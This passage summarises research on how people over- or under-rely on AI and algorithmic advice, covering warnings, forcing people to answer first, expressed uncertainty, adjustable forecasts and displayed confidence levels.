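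General warnings are a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. If a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a warning makes a user 30 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, she will accept six fewer wrong answers but also 24 fewer right ones. A warning improves her judgement only if it lowers her trust more when the system is wrong than when it is right.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to reduce people's overreliance on a program's answers. People had to commit to their own answer before seeing the program's, wait for the program's answer, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when they simply received an explanation with each one, though still too many. They also liked these versions least, which may discourage companies from using them.

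Expressing uncertainty can also reduce overreliance on AI systems. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI system. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. But if a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help people tell which answers are less reliable.

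A small amount of control can help people who trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People who could make these adjustments also forecast better than those who had to accept the algorithm's numbers or do without it.

Knowing when to trust an AI system doesn't always lead to better decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a program's help. When the program displayed a confidence level for each prediction, people relied on it more in the cases where it was more likely to be right. But their final predictions were no more accurate, probably because they had too little information that the program lacked to improve on its doubtful predictions.
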